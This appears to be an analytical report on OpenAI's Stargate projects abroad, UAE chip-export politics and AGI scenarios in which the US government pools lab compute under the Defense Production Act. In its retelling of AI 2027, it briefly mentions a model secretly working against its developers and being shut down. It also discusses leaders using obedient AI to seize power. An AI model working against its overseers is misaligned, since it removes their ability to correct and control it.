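Protecting a data center need not be very expensive. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, cites an estimate from a company that sells walls and shielding for servers that these add about 5% to 7% to the cost of a data center. On a cost of $30 billion, that would be at most $2.1 billion. The estimate doesn't include missile interceptors, and walls don't reassure foreign customers who are nervous about sending their data to a war zone.

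The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran's attempt to scare off investors "did not work", and counts 8 to 10 GW of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Winston Ma of New York University told Fattah and colleagues that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and power, but could end up with "empty servers" without long commitments from American cloud companies. These views are compatible so far, since plans and construction show that Gulf governments are still willing to spend, but it would take signed contracts to show that customers are too.

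### Where the Abu Dhabi site stands

Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that builders had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW by 8 December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was entering commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and other systems. The site was therefore not yet running. Khazna, the G42 company in charge of construction, was also preparing for the next phase.

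The partners promised that the 200 MW would go live in 2026, and they have very nearly kept to that schedule despite a war and six months without chip approvals. That is impressive compared with Lordstown or Milam County. If the 200 MW is IT capacity and the chips deliver as much computing power per watt as Abilene's, the two buildings will provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Abilene has.

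Stargate projects in other countries may not be called Stargate when they open. Fattah and colleagues write that one campus had reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase by September.

### The other countries

Fattah and colleagues reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had pulled back from other international Stargate sites, which they did not name, and had dropped the Stargate name from newer projects. The table lists the last known stage of each project.

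| Country | Announced | Partners and plan | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | May 2025 | G42 and others; 1 GW | First 200 MW built and in testing, December 2026 |
| Norway | July 2025 | Nscale and Aker; 230 MW near Narvik at first | Microsoft reportedly took over capacity meant for OpenAI, spring 2026 |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Nvidia and Nscale | Reportedly paused, April 2026 |
| South Korea | October 2025 | Samsung and SK | Preliminary agreements, October 2025 |
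| Argentina | October 2025 | Sur Energy; up to 500 MW and $25 billion | Letter of intent only, May 2026 |
| India | February 2026 | Tata Group; 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW later | Agreement, February 2026 |
| Japan | Named as a possible location in early 2025 | SoftBank | No definite Stargate site |

The British project had a narrower purpose than the one in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) presented it as a way to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain for specialist uses "where jurisdiction matters". For example, a hospital or ministry might not be allowed to send its data abroad. Such customers are valuable, but there are too few of them to use a gigawatt of computing capacity. OpenAI reportedly blamed energy costs and regulation for the project's pause.

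The data center project in Norway continued after OpenAI stepped back because another company wanted the computers, as also happened with the Abilene expansion that OpenAI turned down. OpenAI is still interested in the region, since its search for small sites included the Nordic countries.

Argentina's project was the least advanced. OpenAI and Sur Energy had signed only a letter of intent, which commits neither side to build. Seven months later, Argentina's economy ministry had not received an application to its incentive program for large investments. The announced cost of $25 billion for 500 megawatts works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, well above Epoch AI's typical figure, so the $25 billion was probably a generous upper limit.

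The UAE project probably survived because the host was willing to pay. An Emirati company builds the site and takes on much of the early risk. In Britain, OpenAI would have had to justify expensive electricity to its investors while it was losing money and had larger campuses to pay for in Ohio and Texas.

### The case for and against building in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf deals mainly argue that they help the United States compete with China. They say a country that builds its data centers around Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models will train its engineers on them and find it expensive to switch. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology. Supporters also argue that if Washington refused to sell, Gulf governments would buy from Chinese companies, and the United States would lose both the sales and its influence.

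It is unclear how much of this the 2025 agreement achieved. DW cites a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, according to which the UAE had already cut all its AI ties with China in 2023 after pressure from Washington. If so, the agreement may have rewarded the UAE for something it had already done. A defender of the agreement could reply that the UAE has balanced between the US and China for years and could go back to China if it got nothing for leaving.

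Critics fear four different things, and some are easier to prevent than others.

Someone could smuggle chips from the UAE to China. This is fairly hard to hide at a large cluster, because the chips sit in heavy racks that inspectors can count. Chips are easier to steal from a small warehouse without a well-known tenant.

A Chinese company could use chips in Abu Dhabi remotely by renting computing time. Counting racks would not reveal this, so the two governments rely on "know your customer" checks, which require a cloud company to establish who its users are. But a customer can hide behind a shell company, and G42 has a commercial reason to accept customers. The risk is lower at Stargate UAE if OpenAI is the only user.

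To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put a copy of it on computers there, where it could be stolen. A thief would have the result of years of research, and export licensing could not undo the theft. The risk depends on which models OpenAI sends and who can enter the building. OpenAI has promised to keep improving its physical and digital security, but G42 is building the site, and the man who controls G42 also oversees the UAE's national security.

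Chips installed in Abu Dhabi are chips that the United States does not have at home. The Emirati promise of matching investment offsets this loss only if the money pays for American data centers that nobody would otherwise have built. The first gigawatt is small next to the more than 10 GW that OpenAI has under contract at home and elsewhere. The full 5 GW would be a greater concern, because the US government might come to depend on an ally's territory, within range of Iranian missiles, for computing power it considered vital.

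The July 2026 rule made the first two risks harder to manage. When each shipment needed a license, officials could ask for better safeguards before approving the next one. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies like G42. The April 2027 deadline gives officials one more chance to set conditions.

### The president's family business

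Democrats in Congress also object to the rule because companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoun did business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to Trump's family, while Trump's administration was deciding which chips the UAE could have.

In one of the two main dealings, MGX used USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token, in this case one meant to always be worth one dollar. The issuer gives customers tokens for their dollars and can earn interest on the dollars until someone cashes in the tokens. At a hypothetical 4%, $2 billion would earn World Liberty $80 million a year. The payment became public about two weeks before Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the campus.

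The other is a share purchase. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the royal behind G42 and MGX had "secretly bought a 49% stake" in World Liberty. She put Trump's gain from the deal at $263 million, citing the president's financial disclosure, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). She called the export rule corrupt and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify. Other Senate Democrats asked for hearings on whether the investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

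The White House has responded to such criticism by saying that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflicts of interest. But Trump knows that the company is connected to his family, and he benefits when it does well, no matter who runs it.

That still doesn't show that the administration allowed the chip shipments in return for the money. CNBC noted that the rule contains no evidence that World Liberty influenced the decision, and the administration had other reasons for it. The UAE had helped in the war, American companies wanted to sell there, and Biden had already named the country a major defense partner in 2024. Eight American companies also got license-free shipments. The promise to MGX looks most like a favor, because the department singled out one investment fund for friendly treatment without putting it on the list.

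The dispute is likely to resume before G42's approval expires. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Warren would be in line to lead the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls and could then call the hearings itself.

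## How AGI scenarios have the government pool compute

American officials can stop a chip shipment to Abu Dhabi, but they don't decide what OpenAI runs there or in Texas. Several AGI scenarios predict that the government will pool the compute of multiple frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and then decide what those labs run.

The most detailed version is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional lab, OpenBrain, month by month until the lab develops superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and meant the story as a prediction, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

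### China merges its labs first

In *AI 2027*, China pools its compute before the United States does because it is behind in AI. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader responds by nationalizing AI research.

The companies have to start sharing information immediately. Over the next year, their best researchers join a group led by DeepCent and share algorithms, data and computers. Most new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 the site has 60% of China's AI compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents drawing 4 GW, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere.

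The story mentions no particular law, since an order from the Communist Party is enough. Some compute still stays outside the project. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to *AI 2027* that some of China's chips run ordinary internet services or sit in many small clusters, and that some companies don't want to contribute everything they have.

### OpenBrain gets its rivals' compute

The American government takes longer, and it needs the companies' agreement:

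1. In February 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models. A White House memo lists full nationalization as an option, but the president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. He adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract instead.
2. In August, officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if America's lead is in danger. They would take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.
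3. In October, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its developers. The government expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials.
4. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts the model down and returns to weaker ones that people can monitor, which costs it most of its lead over DeepCent.
5. In November, the president negotiates with the other companies. Their leaders accept a "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. He then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

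Getting its rivals' computers raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, but this happens only in the "slowdown" ending. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue and OpenBrain never gets them. The same two percentages appear in the August plan, before the story splits.

In the story, American companies have 70% of the world's compute, so OpenBrain's rivals together have 50% and give up three-fifths of it. They keep the rest because, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it is too scattered, too hard to secure or already running critical services.

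The story's figures for China make it possible to estimate the number of chips. If 5 million H100-equivalents are 60% of China's compute, and China has 10% of the world's, then OpenBrain goes from about 17 million to 42 million. That is roughly 41 times the capacity of Abilene. (One of the story's technical notes gives the project 100 million, which doesn't fit these shares.)

Afterwards, the AI Futures Project puts the Oversight Committee in charge, so the president, who brings about the transfer, has to share control. The committee has five to ten technology executives, some from the former rivals, and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee has to approve changes to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. Members can also read each other's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others.

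The deal with the rival companies is the least certain step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the rivals' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. They write that resistance would make the August plan "a huge political and legal nightmare". An executive can't simply give away equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, because shareholders could sue. Labs that rent their computers, as OpenAI does at Abilene, would also need their cloud companies, landlords and lenders to cooperate.

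### "The Project" in *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, predicted a larger merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

He compares the path there to the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed Covid until it was very close and then spent trillions of dollars within weeks. In his account, AI keeps improving until leading scientists and officials agree that superintelligence is near. A frightening event then forces the government to act, such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs.

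Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and he doesn't name a law that the government would use. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The project would use every chip it could find and build a new trillion-dollar cluster. In *AI 2027*, pooling compute mostly means moving existing computers.

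The legal form might be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government. Stargate LLC partly fit this form, since its founders included a lab and a cloud company. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* called Stargate a step toward Aschenbrenner's project and noted that its planned yearly spending was about equal to the Manhattan Project's cost as a share of the economy. But Stargate LLC was supposed to supply one lab, and the government was not a partner. In Aschenbrenner's version, several labs join, and the venture is "functionally a project of the national security state".

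He compares the companies to Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private firms that build weapons for the Defense Department. He admits that this would give companies an unusually large role in superintelligence, given how dangerous he expects it to be. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government does not let them keep finished weapons.

Part of this forecast is already due. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the DPA for such a project. Most of Aschenbrenner's technical predictions had done better. His forecast for the Project itself runs to 2028.

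Competition between the labs may also make a merger harder than either scenario assumes. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. A 2026 variation, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, because several companies really were competing for the lead at the start of that year. In such a close race, a president would find it harder to justify giving everything to one lab, and the others would have more to lose by agreeing.

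### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three remaining parts, Titles I, III and VII. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how a pooled AI project might use them.

| Power | What it lets the government do | Possible use for pooling |
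|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Make a company accept a federal contract and fill it before other orders | Buy computing time ahead of a cloud company's other customers |
| Allocation (Title I) | Direct materials, services and facilities toward national defense | Send scarce chips to one project |
| Finance (Title III) | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Help to pay for chips or power plants |
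| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Let competitors cooperate, with a defense against antitrust suits | Let labs share compute and research |

A priority order could change who uses a data center without changing who owns it. For example, if the government ordered computing time from Oracle, Oracle might have to serve the government before OpenAI. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips could plausibly meet that test.

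Title III offers too little money for a project of this size unless Congress adds more. The DPA's fund can carry over only $750 million in unspent money each year, about 2% of Abilene's estimated cost. The Defense Department requested $30.4 billion for DPA work in 2027, nearly enough to build Abilene, but the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

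#### Whether it is still in force

The government was still using the DPA in October 2026, although most of the law's powers were due to expire on 30 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains that Congress set that date in December 2025, when it extended the law by eight months.

On 22 October Trump invoked the DPA to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Congress had therefore presumably extended the law again. Both cases used the law's financial powers, but a pooled project would depend more on Title I.

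The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, so the government could still use that section to bring willing labs together even if Congress let the rest of the act lapse.

Congress may also narrow Title I. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This might not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves, as Trump did for energy. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would limit some powers over the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. Such a limit would make the DPA a poor basis for a permanent merger.

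#### Whether it could force a transfer

In August, OpenBrain's supporters in the White House plan to take data centers from one company and give them to another, but the DPA probably doesn't allow that. The original law allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

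*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reads the DPA more broadly, suggesting that the government might be able to centralize AGI development by compelling companies to accept contracts. That is more plausible than seizure, because Title I lets the president impose contracts. But a contract to supply computing time leaves the company with its buildings, chips and researchers. An order to sell its data centers or merge with a competitor would stretch the law much further, and the company would almost certainly challenge it in court.

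A threat may be enough to get a company to negotiate. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its model Claude. ExoBrain (2026), a weekly newsletter, reported that if Anthropic refused, the government could compel it under the DPA or designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive answered with a public letter, and the Pentagon later made the designation. The dispute was about the terms on which the government could use one company's model, so even if the Pentagon had won completely, no compute would have moved to a rival.

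The November deal in *AI 2027* is therefore easier to reconcile with the law than the August plan. The companies sell their compute and agree not to sue, and the DPA mainly helps the president organize the deal. This is close to Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger. Neither scenario explains how the government would get a large company's data centers if that company refused.

### How large a pooled project could be

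A national project could train a model with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI. Berg and Ho looked into the question because a commission that advises Congress on China had made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in November 2024.

They assume that the government starts the project, combines private compute, and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. For Apollo that was 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year today. The calculation then goes as follows:

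1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware.
2. Chips do 30% more work per dollar each year, so the three years buy about four times as much computing power as the first year alone.
3. At the 2025 price of an H100, this comes to 1.7 × 10²² operations per second at 16-bit precision. Training at 8-bit precision doubles the speed.
4. The project uses 40% of that speed for 100 days, which gives **1.2 × 10²⁹ operations**.

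Their second method adds the AI hardware already in the United States to what American companies would buy anyway. It gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results and is about 500 times the compute of the largest model at the time.

This would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend. Combining the compute that companies already have would account for about one of those years, because it would give the largest project four or five times as much as it has now. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's compute increases by a factor of only 2.5, because it starts with a large share and can't use everything its rivals have.

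Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW and conclude that electricity would not hold the project back much. The 7.4 GW estimate looks low compared with Epoch AI's later data on Stargate. The same computing power would require 22 GW of IT capacity with Abilene's chips, and about 9 GW even with the better chips Epoch AI expects in New Mexico in late 2028.

They also note that companies had planned 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027, and that the DPA could give the project's orders priority. This would help the project more than the country, because other buyers of scarce turbines would wait longer. As an alternative, they suggest expanding Abilene, where they assumed developers were planning 3.4 GW, nearly three times what the campus has.

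Berg and Ho acknowledge that their study leaves out several other obstacles. A war over Taiwan could prompt the government to start such a project but also cut off its supply of chips. Large orders could raise chip prices. Researchers would need time for smaller test runs before using so much compute in a single run.

The capital spending of five technology companies in 2025 was already well above the $244 billion in the estimate, so the budget is less of an obstacle than it seemed. Washington would therefore gain more from combining the companies' computers than from matching Apollo's budget.

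### The case for a single project

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. If China can steal a finished model, it benefits from American compute without paying for it. He doubts that a private company could resist a determined Chinese intelligence agency without invasive vetting and monitoring of its staff, a secure workplace and government protection of its data centers.

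The government could require much of this without merging any companies. A merger would leave fewer companies to protect, but one successful theft would then expose everything. A merger also would not fix every weakness. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how a national project could work, warns that American data centers rely on important components made in China, many of which could be compromised. OpenBrain would still have these components after buying its rivals' data centers.

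A second argument is that pooling gives a project time to work on safety. Labs that compete closely can't easily stop to investigate a warning sign, because a competitor may overtake them. A single project with a long lead could "spend some of our lead" on safety, as Aschenbrenner puts it. In *AI 2027*, the transfer gives OpenBrain five times as much compute as DeepCent, which lets it make up the time it lost by switching to safer models. This is the best argument for pooling in either scenario, because the extra compute has a specific use that competing labs could not easily agree on.

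Pooling compute only works if the people in charge choose to slow down. A president who created the project to beat China might use the whole lead to go faster. In *AI 2027*, the decision to slow down passes by two votes, before the government pools the compute.

Aschenbrenner also argues that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, which Americans would not let a company's chief executive command. He writes that courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

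### The case against it

The clearest reason to worry about this comes from the AI Futures Project's own story, in which a committee of 10 to 20 people controls the superintelligence after the transfer and has power over everyone else. The story ends happily because the committee mostly uses this power well, but nothing outside the committee would have stopped it from using it badly.

The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about whether the old restraints on a president would still work. A president who wants to break the law today needs thousands of people to help, and many of them can refuse. The AI Futures Project describes how a leader could replace those people with AI that always obeys. If that became possible, courts and Congress could still object, but they would have fewer officials and soldiers to rely on. Aschenbrenner is right that the chief executive of a private lab could abuse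 the same power. With several labs, though, anyone who tried to seize power would face others with comparable AI.

A single project could also make the race with China more dangerous. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead gives it time to be careful but leaves China with less reason to be careful. American pooling convinces China's leaders that they may never catch up, and they consider going to war if they can't get both countries to slow down. Talks about a slowdown lead to nothing.

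Supporters of the merger can reply that China had already pooled its labs in the story, so American restraint had not prevented a race. They can also argue that China would negotiate more seriously with one strong project than with six labs that can't make promises for each other. Both replies depend on how China would interpret the merger, and a project that Washington compared to building the atomic bomb probably wouldn't reassure China.

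Finally, a merged project can repeat the same mistake throughout its work. Separate labs try different safety methods and their researchers criticize each other's work, so if one lab misjudges a model, another may notice. A merger could preserve some of this by bringing rivals inside, and in *AI 2027* the leaders of the other labs do think less of OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. But once they were colleagues, they would need the committee's permission to try something else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether to centralize, but it warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving the labs as they are. It proposes seven safeguards based on interviews with experts.

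### What others propose instead

Kokotajlo's group has since recommended nearly the opposite of the transfer it described. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI labs more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the plan as an attempt to describe an AI transition that people could be proud of. This is not necessarily a change of position, because the group had warned in 2025 that it did not endorse many of the choices in either ending of *AI 2027*.

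Plan A also uses transparency to deal with the race between the United States and China. Each would let the other see much more of its AI research, according to Lawfare's interview with Kokotajlo, so neither would have to assume that the other was secretly ahead. This avoids the danger of a single American project but requires more trust than the two governments in *AI 2027* ever reach.

Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that depend on how much compute the United States has compared with China. In the better one, the US government tightens export controls and American companies keep their advantage. Export controls require much less government control over American labs than a merger would.

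Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the government should turn both labs into public agencies if investors abandon them. It would separate their product development from their computing operations and run product development like a national laboratory, with oversight from Congress. Anthropic's record stock-market listing showed that investors have not abandoned it. If they did abandon OpenAI and the government took it over, the government would get its models and researchers but would still have to pay Oracle and SB Energy for the computers and buildings.

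## How presidential endorsement differs from government direction

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both start from conditions much like today's, with a few leading labs, enormous data centers and a race with China. In both, the government ends up deciding, or helping to decide, what the most powerful computers run. Trump has helped OpenAI's partners with land, permits and money for a power plant, but OpenAI alone still decides what Stargate's computers run.

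### Stargate beside the scenarios' projects

| | Stargate in late 2026 | *AI 2027*, after the transfer | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Probably Oracle at Abilene; Oracle or SoftBank at most planned sites | OpenBrain, which buys most of its rivals' compute | Perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and the government |
| Who decides what they run | OpenAI | A committee of executives and officials | In effect, the national security agencies |
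| Who pays | Lenders, shareholders and customers; Japan for the Ohio gas plant | OpenBrain pays its rivals | Congress pays for chips and power |
| What happens to rival labs | They keep their compute and go on competing | Their AGI projects effectively end | They merge into the project |
| What security duties follow | None announced with the president's backing at home; export rules abroad | Requirements in OpenBrain's defense contract | Researchers move to a secure location |
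| Who can stop it | Lenders, suppliers, states and counties, one site at a time | The committee, or a court if a rival sues | The president, or Congress by refusing money |

Ownership is a poor guide to whether the government directs a project. OpenBrain is still a company after the transfer, and Aschenbrenner expects private firms to be partners in his project. In both scenarios, the government gains control by having a say in how the computers are used and by leaving no comparable American lab outside the project. A president could do that without buying any chips, and the government could own part of a company without directing it.

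Stargate differs most from the scenarios in how rival labs are treated. Trump took no chips from Google or Anthropic when he presented OpenAI's plan, and some of his later help was available to them too. His tariff exemption for servers, for example, covers every American data center.

The president's backing changed little about security. Aschenbrenner argued for a government project mainly because he thought a private lab couldn't keep its models safe from Chinese spies. The conditions SB Energy accepted in Ohio cover the cleanup and the electricity supply, but not the protection of OpenAI's models. The US government is stricter about the chips sent to Abu Dhabi, since exporters must check who will receive and use them.

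Many people can delay a Stargate campus, but they can't stop OpenAI from training a particular model once the computers are running. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a committee can halt the training of a dangerous model within days, and hardly anyone outside it can stop the committee from acting.

### Where the Ohio campus blurs the line

In Pike County, Trump went beyond endorsement by choosing which site would receive a $33 billion power plant. Electricity is among the hardest things for a new campus to get, so that choice also influences which lab gets compute.

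Trump chose a site and a developer, and OpenAI became the tenant only later. No announced federal condition would have stopped SB Energy from leasing the campus to Google or Anthropic instead. If the aim had been to strengthen one lab, as in *AI 2027*, the government would presumably have wanted a say in choosing the tenant.

SB Energy's commitment to help the grid in emergencies could force some of the computers to stop for a few hours, but officials would have no say in what the machines did afterwards. The government therefore directs the Ohio campus's power supply, while private companies direct its computing.

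### How much compute each lab has

OpenAI used slightly more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover research, training and inference at five American labs. The world shares below assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating, which is the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

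| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five labs | Share of the world | Chips the company owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28.4% | 11% | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 25.8% | 10% | About 25% of the world total |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19.4% | 7% | Almost none |
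| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16.3% | 6% | About 10% of the world total |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10.0% | 4% | Most of what it uses |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The world total is also uncertain because chips take time to install. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay. If the delay was six months, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share rises to nearly 15%.

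#### Owning chips and using them

Google owns roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as OpenAI uses. Its lab probably gets less than half of them, since Google rents many to cloud customers and needs others for products such as search. Meta similarly divides its chips between its lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Its *AI Chip Owners* treats Oracle as the owner of the Stargate chips it rents to OpenAI. Each new Stargate building that Oracle fills with chips therefore adds to OpenAI's share of the compute in use and to the cloud companies' share of the compute owned.

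A government that tried to take OpenAI's compute would have to deal with its suppliers, including Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave. That might make pooling the labs' compute easier in one respect, because a few cloud companies serve several labs. But these companies also have other customers, which gives them a reason to resist.

#### What a merger would change

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a group is. It is the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 1 if one lab has everything and approaches 0 if many small labs have equal amounts. When labs with shares *a* and *b* merge, the new share is *a + b*, and the index rises by:

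**(a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab**

For the five labs in the table, the index is 0.222. If the government merged OpenAI (0.284) with Anthropic (0.194), the new lab would have 48% of the five labs' compute, and the index would rise by 2 × 0.284 × 0.194, or 0.110.

Stargate works differently because it adds computers. Two of Abilene's eight buildings were running by the end of 2025, so the other six have since added about 764,000 H100-equivalents. The second row of the next table adds these and changes nothing else.

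| | OpenAI's share of the five labs | Compute at labs outside it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 28% | 4.4 million | 0.222 |
| With six more buildings at Abilene | 36% | 4.4 million | 0.244 |
| With Anthropic merged into OpenAI | 48% | 3.2 million | 0.332 |

The merger raises the index five times as much as the construction does. For rough comparison, US antitrust agencies presume under their 2023 guidelines that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 0.01 and leaves it above 0.18. Regulators normally apply the index to sales, so it only approximates the power that comes with compute.

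The same merger would raise the index by only 0.016 if the index covered all the world's AI compute, because most chips are outside the five labs. The five-lab figure is more useful for judging who could train a frontier model, and the world figure is more useful for judging who could run AI services.

Even a merger of all five labs would have only 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the operating total, compared with the 50% that OpenBrain ends up with in the scenario. To reach half, the government would need another 1.9 million from cloud companies or other users.

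*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may therefore be shrinking despite Abilene, although the construction example assumes that OpenAI's rivals are not expanding.

Stargate can still raise rivals' costs without taking anything from them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. Smaller labs and universities have to pay the higher price.

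AI companies also get compute from rivals without a president's help. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In *AI 2027*, one lab gets another's computers only after a president uses emergency powers. SpaceX agreed to provide its computers in exchange for rent, and it kept both the chips and its own AI lab.

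### The Genesis Mission

The nearest real case of state-directed compute in the United States is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI for scientific research. Trump created it on 24 November 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of his order, he calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. It is supposed to work as follows:

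1. The energy secretary connects the department's supercomputers, cloud computing and scientific data in one secure platform.
2. The secretary proposes at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The president's science adviser expands the list with other agencies.
3. The agencies taking part use the platform for research on those challenges.
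4. Companies and universities join by agreement. The secretary sets rules on who owns the results and vets the people who want access.

Officials decide what this platform is for, but they are pooling the government's own computers and whatever companies choose to contribute. The order gives the secretary no power to take a lab's chips or stop its research, and the program depends on money from Congress.

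The Genesis Mission also has a different purpose. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads it, is trying to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department reported 297 projects in the first year in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Although that title mentions "super intelligence", the mission spreads work across 297 teams, which is almost the opposite of concentrating compute on one model.

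The sums for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission are small beside private spending. In July, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) put the figure at $5 billion. That is a tenth of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Japan, the mission's first foreign partner, plans to contribute $500 million over five years, according to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Japan is to provide 67 times as much for the gas plant in Ohio.

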